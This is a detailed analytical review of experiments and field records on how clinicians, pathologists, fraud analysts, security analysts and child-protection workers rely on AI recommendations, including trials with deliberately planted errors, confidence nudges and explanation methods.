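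A later eye-tracking study offers evidence on whether such errors come from judgement or attention. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers the typical radiologist detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion. The radiologists also looked at those cases less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention, but shorter gazes alone cannot establish the cause, because the radiologists may have stopped looking sooner after accepting the AI's suggestion.

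### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Unlike the radiologists in the mammography experiment, a physician with access to a chatbot can choose whether to consult it and may have been trained in its weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether such physicians still accept the chatbot's mistakes.

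Between June and August 2025, researchers recruited 44 physicians from medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of fictitious patients. They could choose whether to consult conventional sources and a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each vignette. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

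Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

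These averages understate the effect in the vignettes that contained errors, because both groups received correct advice on the other three. If both groups averaged 84.9% on those three, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the rest. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may never have seen the errors.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have unaided. If unaided physicians would have scored 62% on these vignettes, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole difference arose because correct advice helped the other group. If they would have scored 75%, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 13 points on each vignette where it appeared. The results fit either case. Qazi and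 colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, which is plausible, but they did not measure what each physician would have decided alone.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and co-authors in which 572 clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states judged the cause of acute respiratory failure in nine vignettes. They judged two without help to establish a baseline, and a systematically biased model reduced their accuracy. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites another simulated study in which incorrect recommendations reduced healthcare professionals' accuracy to significantly below baseline. Wrong advice can therefore do harm, but neither result shows how much of the 14-point difference in Pakistan reflects such harm.

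### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the effect automation bias, because any wrong information would produce it. On this view, a wrong answer from a chatbot misleads a physician in much the same way as one from a textbook or a colleague.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the advice's source from the effect of its errors, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only its correctness differed. Separating the two would require another group that received the same wrong text from a human source, as in experiments that compare human and machine advice.

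Automation bias requires only that people favour a machine's recommendation over other evidence, not that they trust machines more than colleagues. A physician who suspects a blood clot in the lung but drops the idea because ChatGPT suggests pneumonia shows automation bias, even if a senior colleague could have changed her mind just as easily. It is less clear that the term applies to a physician who had no idea what was wrong and took the only suggestion available. The trial did not record which of these happened, and this is a stronger reason to question the label than the lack of a human adviser.

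Despite the objection, the main finding still matters to a hospital that relies on physicians to catch a chatbot's errors, because physicians with 20 hours of relevant training missed many of them. The cause matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy. If physicians trust computers too much, teaching them how computers fail might help. If they struggle to spot a plausible error from any source, they need a quicker way to check what they read. The training evidently did not solve the problem, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced the effect because every participant had received it.

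### Adding a warning light

Telling physicians which recommendations are doubtful is one way to make checking quicker. In a press release on the mammography experiment, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported Dratsch's suggestion that an AI system could show the probability of each output.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in June 2026, tested whether a nudge, a prompt meant to influence behaviour without restricting it, could reduce automation bias in 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians judged six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received the nudge. This group first saw a general message reporting ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark,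 to give them a realistic expectation. Each recommendation then carried an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Half of the recommendations were correct, so physicians who became suspicious of all of them could have lost as much on the correct ones as they gained on the incorrect ones. The overall improvement suggests that the nudge did more than make physicians generally distrustful. But the interval is wide, and the true benefit could be very small.

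The traffic light was more than a nudge because it gave physicians new evidence about whether the answer was right, in effect a second opinion from three other machines. Physicians may have examined the flagged cases more carefully, or they may have shifted their reliance from ChatGPT to the light. Their scores would be the same either way, but physicians who relied on the light would have no protection when it was wrong. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it cannot show whether the benchmark message contributed anything.

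Planted errors probably give this remedy an advantage. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations but had no reason to alter the other models, so those models had a good chance of detecting the errors. If all the models had learned the same mistake from similar medical texts, they might all give it a high rating. Inherited errors are especially likely to be shared in this way, and a green light beside one could make a physician more confident in it.

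### Physicians with the outcomes in front of them

In practice, physicians may eventually see what happens to patients after following a recommendation, and could learn from this that the system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way in two experiments with 223 doctors.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

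The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and 56% of the others. After the last patient, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. Vinas and colleagues took 50 as the right answer for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%. The average ratings were 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity one.

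The physicians' own choices had made the labels look better than they were. A physician who treated patients at the average rates, and whose patients recovered at exactly the programmed rates, would have seen roughly the following.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Treated patients who recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Untreated patients | 3.2 | 13.3 |
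| Untreated patients who recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All recoveries, out of 30 | 19.4 (65%) | 14.4 (48%) |

More of the supposedly sensitive patients recovered, but only because more of them got the drug. To discover that the labels were worthless, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, which would have shown 70% recovering in both. As a result of the mistake, about five fewer of every 30 patients labeled low-sensitivity recovered than of every 30 labeled high-sensitivity.

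In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labeled high-sensitivity and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. They had treated most of the first group, which left few untreated patients for comparison.

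The scale may exaggerate how badly the physicians misjudged the drug. A physician who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recover would answer 70 for both groups in both experiments. The physicians' ratings for the high-sensitivity group were close to that, but their ratings for the low-sensitivity group were about 20 points lower. The difference between the groups is therefore stronger evidence of misjudgment than the high ratings are.

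The physicians could reasonably follow the labels at the start, when they knew nothing else about the patients or the drug. The treatment rates cover all 60 patients, including these early ones. The final ratings are better evidence that the physicians failed to learn, because by then they had seen every outcome.

The results also give some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In earlier experiments by the same team, anonymous internet users made the same mistakes with a classification that the researchers did not explicitly describe as coming from AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability detectably affected how they used the drug. People may defer to an official-looking category whether a person or an AI assigned it. But nobody randomly assigned physicians to an AI label or a human one, so this evidence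 is only suggestive.

Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on them to report their own profession. They point out that most physicians learn to work within tested classifications and not to challenge them without a strong reason. The researchers did not specify in the instructions whether the AI system was validated or experimental, and they think warning the physicians that it was experimental might have led them to weigh the outcomes more seriously.

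### A working model and a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues avoided two of the problems with the trial of AI-trained physicians by recording each expert's judgment without AI and using a working model that made its own errors.

In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Some genetic tests need a minimum proportion of tumour cells to work, so if a pathologist overestimates the proportion, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. The experts first judged all 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with a model's estimate. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

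The researchers trained the model on one set of breast cancer images, but took the study images from three sets, including one of colorectal cancer. The model was very accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest, as can happen when a hospital uses a model on samples unlike the data the model was trained on.

The researchers counted a consultation as negative if a pathologist's estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test, and moved to the wrong side after she saw the model's estimate. For example, if the true figure is 22%, a pathologist might first estimate 20%, then settle on 30% after seeing the model's estimate of 40%. Negative consultations made up about 7% of all the assisted judgements, although the model improved the experts' performance overall.

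That 7% is a share of all judgements, including those on images where the model was right and no negative consultation could occur, so it is not the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice. If the model was on the wrong side of the 25% line for a quarter of the judgements, for example, the rate among those would be 28%. However, some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the model. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and an expert who judged the same image twice without help would sometimes cross the 25% line. A group that repeated the task without the model would have shown how often this happens and how much of the overall improvement came from practice, since every expert worked unaided first.

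Limited time did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made them more severe. In the example, a pathologist in a hurry might move from 20% to 36% instead of 30%. She makes one error in either case, but her estimate is now 14 points from the truth instead of eight. The researchers measured this movement with a version of the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

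A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the model, and 1 means that she adopted its estimate. The unhurried pathologist has a weight of (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5, and the hurried one 0.8. In a statistical model of the whole experiment, the AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. The AI's influence grew when time was short, though the experts' first estimates still counted for slightly more.

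A weight near one half may not be a bias, because averaging the two estimates is sensible if the model is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes. Averaging will still sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. The effect of time pressure is harder to defend, because a shorter deadline does not make the model more accurate, although it may make the expert less so. More experienced pathologists relied on the model less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the model relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an assisted decision is poor evidence that she has checked it.

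The time result means that counting wrong decisions in a review queue may not show the full effect of a tighter quota. When the decision is an amount, such as a dose or a payment, the organisation also needs to measure how far each decision was from the correct amount.

### Advice that clinicians use badly or too little

In some experiments, clinicians would have done better to give AI more attention, although the trials with planted errors might suggest that they should give it less.

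In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with symptoms of a possible heart problem. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, saw advice from GPT-4 after each one and could then change their answer. For the first two questions the advice was a prepared response, and for the last two the physicians could ask the chatbot their own questions.

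Half of the physicians saw a white male patient, and the other half saw a Black female patient who spoke from the same script. With the advice, average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second, leaving the initial difference between the groups almost unchanged.

Much of the improvement came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. Goh and colleagues took the physicians' willingness to abandon their first answer as evidence against the worry that physicians would dismiss a computer's advice.

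The same willingness could do harm if the advice were wrong. When the researchers gave the case to newer versions of ChatGPT in May 2024, the model sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have supported a physician who had mistakenly chosen it. The experiment covered a single case and included no deliberately wrong advice, so it shows that physicians can benefit from good recommendations but doesn't show whether they can tell good ones from bad.

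Goh and colleagues also summarise two earlier trials. In one, physicians using a language model diagnosed no better than physicians using conventional resources, although the model alone did better than either group. In the other, on treatment decisions, the model improved physicians' performance, but they did no better than the model alone.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why good predictions may fail to help. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Some readings came with the model's estimated probability of each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The model did not have the clinical history, which included test results, vital signs and the treating doctor's notes.

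The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance, whereas the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the model's predictions, so they had not ignored it. The predictions improved their performance when the model was very confident and worsened it when the model was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of a case and harmed the performance of those who were confident.

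Agarwal and colleagues compared this behaviour with Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, and found two departures from it. First, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. For example, a radiologist who thinks a condition is 50% likely might raise her estimate to only 75% when the model's prediction should raise it to 90%. That is still an improvement on 50%, and in the researchers' theory, a person who makes only this mistake always gains from assistance.

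The second departure, according to the analysis, was that radiologists treated the model's predictions as independent of their own information when the two overlapped. This can make assistance harmful. Suppose that half the patients in some group have pneumonia. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 70%, and the model also reports 70%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, each would multiply the odds by 7/3, giving odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. But if the model responded to the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and the chance is still 70%. A radiologist who starts treatment at 80% and assumes the two estimates are independent would treat a patient she should have left alone.

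Agreement between a reviewer and a model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and even weaker if the model learned from people who shared the reviewer's habits.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, and few to a radiologist with the model's help. This would change if radiologists learned to combine the model's predictions with their own judgment properly. The calculation also depends on the reference standard, which came from five experienced chest radiologists at one hospital. The researchers got similar results when they constructed the standard in other ways, but a mistake common to the whole profession would still count as a correct answer.

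These findings do not contradict the experiments with planted errors. Anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong than when it is right, so a drop in accuracy does not show that they gave it too much weight. Suppose a model is right in 96 of 100 cases, and a physician working alone would be right in 80, including the four that the model gets wrong. If she accepts the model's recommendation in half of the cases where they disagree, she loses two right answers and gains ten, for a total of 88. An experimenter who tested her only on the model's four errors would see her accept half of them and conclude that she relies on the model too much, even though she would have been right in 96 cases if she had always followed it.

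### What vignettes and planted errors leave out

Whether a clinician relies too much on a system depends partly on how often the system is wrong, and in most experiments with planted errors, the researchers set the error rate.

| Experiment | Where the errors came from | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted in 12 of 40 suggestions | Right and wrong suggestions |
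| Qazi and colleagues | Planted in 3 of 6 vignettes | Flawed and error-free advice |
| The nudge trial | Planted in 3 of 6 vignettes | Flawed advice with and without the nudge |
| Vinas and colleagues | Meaningless labels on all 60 patients | Patients with each label |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | Estimates before and after advice |
| Goh and colleagues | No planted errors | Answers before and after advice |
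| Agarwal and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | Readings with and without predictions |

A trial with a high error rate needs fewer cases, whereas one with a single wrong recommendation in a hundred would need thousands. But the overall accuracy measured at a high error rate applies only to systems that fail equally often. If inexperienced radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the mammography experiment, they would be right about 62% of the time when 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 77% of the time when 5% were. This adjustment assumes that they would treat wrong suggestions the same way at both error rates, but they might check less carefully if errors were rare, and so miss a larger share of them.

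Some experiments show clinicians only correct AI output. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays with an AI system that was right every time. In the subtle cases, an alert led them to order a CT scan for about two-thirds of the collapsed lungs they had first missed. The researchers acknowledge that this design cannot reveal automation bias.

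Experimenters usually plant errors that a competent physician could detect from the facts in the vignette, since other errors would be a poor test of whether she checks. Inherited errors are harder to detect, because the physician may be prone to the same mistakes. Physicians therefore probably catch a larger share of planted errors than they would of inherited ones. To study inherited errors, researchers would have to collect real mistakes from past decisions, train a model that repeats them, and show its recommendations to new physicians.

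Vignettes also remove part of a physician's work, because someone has already chosen which facts to include and described them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging study, used written descriptions instead of scans, and cautions that participants did not interpret images directly. This design cannot test whether a radiologist would have overlooked a shadow that the software left unmarked, because the description already mentions the shadow.

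*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used a more realistic simulation, in which physicians interviewed a simulated patient by voice. The simulator answered only the questions they asked, so they had to find the relevant facts themselves. The researchers included an unassisted condition and recorded when physicians submitted a diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion on the screen. But a simulated patient cannot come to harm, and physicians may be more careful, or more hurried, with a real one.

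*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, gives some reason for caution about the experiments. It compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plan. They took this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions, including mistaken ones, that physicians would have reached without it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to know which of the chatbot's assessments were wrong and what the physicians did in those cases.

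## Controlled experiments with professional fraud analysts

At a large online retailer, a model scores every payment for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves low-scoring payments and declines high-scoring ones, and analysts review the rest. Two experiments tested whether seeing the score helps the analysts. Both involved the same retailer, model and three professional analysts, but seeing the score reduced the analysts' accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

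*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment. The analysts judged 200 past payments using only the transaction data, such as addresses and card history, then another 200 with the model's score as well. They could only approve or decline each payment. The researchers picked the payments so that half were fraudulent.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues brought the task closer to the analysts' daily work. They kept the true fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and used 500 payments for each condition. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague.

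| | Jesus and colleagues: data only | With score | Amarasinghe and colleagues: data only | With score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments in the sample | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Correct decisions | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Frauds caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Genuine payments declined | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Average time | 59.5 s | 44.6 s | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |
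| Payments escalated | – | – | 5.9% | 2.2% |

In the first experiment, analysts who saw the score were barely more accurate than chance. The evidence that the score reduced their accuracy is not strong (p = 0.08, against a significance threshold of 0.10).

The different fraud rates cannot explain the contradiction by arithmetic alone. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, the score would still have lowered their accuracy, from about 77% to 72%. In the second experiment, on a sample with 50% fraud, it would still have raised accuracy, from about 65% to 69%. So either the analysts behaved differently in the two experiments or chance played a part.

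Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate may have changed the analysts' behaviour. All three knew the system from their work, where most of the payments they review are genuine. A score that meant a 15% chance of fraud at work would have meant a 50% chance in the first experiment, so analysts who read it as they did at work would have approved too many fraudulent payments. That could explain why they caught fewer frauds with the score, but not why they also declined more genuine payments.

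Simple deference to the score also does not fit the first experiment well. If all three analysts had followed the same score, they should have agreed with each other more often, but agreement between pairs of analysts fell from 77% to 63% on the payments that all three reviewed. These were only about an eighth of the payments, and Jesus and colleagues suspected that the small sample contributed to the fall.

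In the second experiment, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, and quicker decisions by the analysts account for about six. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated payment to allow for the senior analyst's work. This adds about 35 seconds to the average time per payment when analysts escalate 5.9% of payments, and about 13 seconds when they escalate 2.2%.

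The researchers also assumed that the senior analyst always decided correctly, so escalating a case could slow the review but never make it less accurate. The analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score, compared with 12% without it, but they caught almost the same share of frauds.

### Counting money instead of mistakes

An analyst who approved every payment in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition, but would have missed every fraud. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it gives the same weight to declining a legitimate payment as to approving a fraudulent one, and the same weight to a $10 payment as to a $1,000 one.

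Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = [(β + δλ) × value of genuine payments declined + α × value of frauds approved] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all genuine payments]

The researchers set λ, a customer's long-term value as a multiple of the current payment, at 3 because customers returned to the retailer an average of 2.3 times in a year. A customer whose payment the retailer declines may pay another way, so β, the chance of losing the sale, is 0.5, while δ, the chance of losing the customer for good, is 0.1. Declining a genuine $100 payment therefore costs the retailer 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, or $80.

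The weight for an approved fraud, α, covers the refund, the lost goods, card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more thieves. The paper gives it as −3, but the sign must be wrong, because the formula adds α to the losses and a negative value would turn every missed fraud into a gain. An earlier version with the same title (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the weight as a penalty of three times the payment. With +3 and payments of equal value, the formula gives a regret of about 10.5% without the score and 9.1% with it, close to the published 9.5% and 8.9%. With −3, the regret without the score would be about −3%.

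In the following example, the retailer receives 100 payments of $100 each, of which 85 are genuine. The possible revenue, including future purchases, is 85 × $100 × 4 = $34,000. The first two rows use round numbers close to the analysts' real error rates.

| | Frauds caught (of 15) | Genuine payments declined (of 85) | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 7 | 16 | 76% | $3,680 | 10.8% |
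| With score | 7 | 10 | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

Approving every payment gives the highest accuracy and the largest loss. With the score, the analysts decline six fewer genuine payments, which raises accuracy by six points but saves only $480, less than the cost of two missed frauds.

In the real data, the fall in regret from 9.5% to 8.9% was not statistically significant, and Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference with any of the many other weights they tried. The experiment could easily have missed a modest saving from the score, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds and one expensive fraud can outweigh many cheap ones. The weights are also partly guesswork. For example, the researchers chose 0.5 for β because they could not tell from their data how often a declined customer completed the purchase another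 way.

### Explanations, real and fake

Both experiments also tested whether analysts do better when they can see why the model gave a payment its score. The researchers used three common explanation methods: LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each listed the six facts that had supposedly moved the score most, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues added two kinds of fake explanation, because any list of facts might make analysts slow down and think. One listed facts picked at random from the model's inputs. The other listed true but irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the card number or the second at which the customer paid.

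| Shown with the data | Average time | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Regret | "I'm sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 24% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 36% |
| Score and random facts | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | Similar to score only |
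| Score and irrelevant facts | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | Similar to score only |

TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and no real explanation significantly improved any measure of their decisions. The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations than with the score alone, but for the real explanations the difference could be due to chance.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the results with the fake explanations as similar. That description may understate the harm from the irrelevant facts. If there were 75 frauds in each condition, the analysts caught about 37 with the score alone and 22 with the irrelevant facts. Chance would produce a gap that large in only one or two of every hundred such comparisons. However, the researchers made many comparisons, and the analysts saw the fake explanations last, when they may have been working differently.

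The effect on confidence was clearer. With real explanations, the analysts were more often sure of their decisions and rated the information more highly, although their decisions were no better. They rated the transaction data with fake explanations lower than the data alone. They could evidently tell a plausible explanation from a silly one, but this did not help them detect fraud. If an organisation asks its reviewers whether explanations help, they may therefore say yes even when the explanations only slow them down.

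In the first experiment, accuracy was 51.0% with the score alone and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations, but the improvement was not significant. The explanations also depended heavily on the method. For the same payment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average fewer than a quarter of their listed facts. One fact appeared in nearly 90% of LIME's lists, so an analyst would soon learn to skip it.

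Interviews after the second experiment suggest why explanations slowed the analysts down. One analyst used them to find parts of the file to look at. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. A third read each one and checked it against the data, but expected to work faster if he came to trust them. The analysts wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments, which would have given them a reason to trust or ignore it.

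### Why the results do not isolate automation bias

The study had only three analysts, too few to give the score to some and withhold it from others, so the researchers randomly divided the payments between conditions. This makes the payments in each condition comparable, but it does not show how other analysts would respond.

All the analysts went through the stages in the same order: data, then score, then explanations. In the second experiment, they approved 71.7% of payments in the first stage, 80.8% in the second and about 86% in the third, with the fake explanations. The information on the screen may have caused this increase, or the analysts may have become more lenient with practice. The second experiment also came after the first, so the analysts had already worked with the same explanations.

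All three analysts saw almost only payments the model was uncertain about. The retailer mainly sent analysts payments that scored between 500 and 617 on the model's scale of 0 to 1,000. A score of 560 gives no clear recommendation that an analyst could wrongly accept. The experiments cannot show what an analyst would do with a fraudulent payment that the model confidently scored at 50, because the retailer would normally approve it without review.

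Above all, neither experiment separately counted the decisions that analysts got wrong because of a misleading score. A gain of six correct decisions in 100 could mean that the score prevented six errors and caused none, or that it prevented 16 and caused ten. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but an organisation would need to worry about automation bias only in the second.

Selective labels could also be a problem. If the retailer declined a payment, the payment's label may be only the verdict of the analyst who reviewed it, and the experiment would reward analysts for repeating a colleague's mistake.

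### Planted errors in phishing reports

Two newer experiments tested larger groups of professionals. Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, compared the work of 52 staff at a bank in Georgia with and without a language-model assistant. The abstract lists measures such as time, accuracy, confidence and workload, but not how often staff followed wrong advice.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran an experiment in a neighbouring field, where security analysts decide whether suspicious emails reported by employees are malicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested an AI agent that the company was preparing to sell for this task, and randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups. The control group saw 25 emails in random order without the agent. The second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified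 as malicious at the top of the queue. The third group had the same order but did not know that an agent had set it.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono collected, so he added some. Each queue included one malicious email with a fabricated verdict of harmless and one harmless email with a fabricated verdict of malicious. For a fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, he reused the agent's reasons for clearing a real one. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it called one harmless, which matched the rates in the queue.

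| Email and verdict | With the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged: analysts who flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared: analysts who cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged: analysts who flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared: analysts who cleared it | 46% | 17% |

The last row provides evidence that the fraud experiments lack. Analysts made an omission error, missing a malicious email, 29 percentage points more often when the agent had cleared it than the control group did unaided (p = 0.001). Some of the gap may have come from the order of the queue, because the wrongly cleared email never appeared among the first five. Comparing the second group with the third would separate the effect of the queue order from that of the agent's verdict, but Bono compared these decisions only with the control group's.

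Bono concluded that analysts do not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, because the six-point difference in the third row was not significant. But each analyst saw only one such email, and the true difference could plausibly be from about −13 to +25 points. Bono had also told the analysts that the agent was wrong four times as often when it flagged an email as when it cleared one, which gave them good reason to trust its decisions to clear emails more than its decisions to flag them.

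The agent's verdicts of "harmless" did more good than harm. Of 20 emails that the agent cleared, 19 were harmless, and the analysts judged about four more of those correctly than the control group did. They were 29 percentage points less likely than the control group to judge the malicious one correctly. The gain was still larger than the loss under Bono's scoring, which gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. With that scoring and the same rates of agreement, the harm would outweigh the gain if more than about 15% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

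Bono argues that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, because they usually agree with it anyway. His figures also support a case for reviewing them. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the company stops about 70%. If analysts also reviewed the cleared emails and caught 54% of the malicious ones among them, the company would stop about 81%. Most reported emails are harmless, so this would take a great deal of work, and a company has to decide whether catching another 11 of every 100 malicious emails is worth it.

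## Records of how recommendations are used in child protection, courts and hospitals

Records of decisions by child-protection staff, judges and hospital doctors show how people use a model's recommendations when their mistakes can hurt someone and they have to answer for them. But outside experiments, nobody marks which recommendations are wrong, and researchers have to work out what the same people would have decided without the model or with a different recommendation.

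### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from the family's official records. The model predicts whether officials will place a child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. If the score for placement is 18 or more for any child, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

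Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for some of the model's inputs. A family with a long history could therefore receive a score as if it had almost none. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real reports of child abuse, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) treats the fault as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one thing for some cases and not for others. The paper compares the score shown to the worker with the score the model should have produced.

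The data covered 11,802 referrals in which the worker was free to decide. After the county introduced the tool, workers chose different cases to investigate, but the share of referrals investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
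| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory on the screen by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, all others | About 30% |

Workers followed 57% of the mistaken mandatory labels, but they would have investigated some of these families anyway. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58% of families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, and presumably fewer of those with lower scores. The mistaken labels probably caused some extra investigations, but many fewer than 57 per 100 labels.

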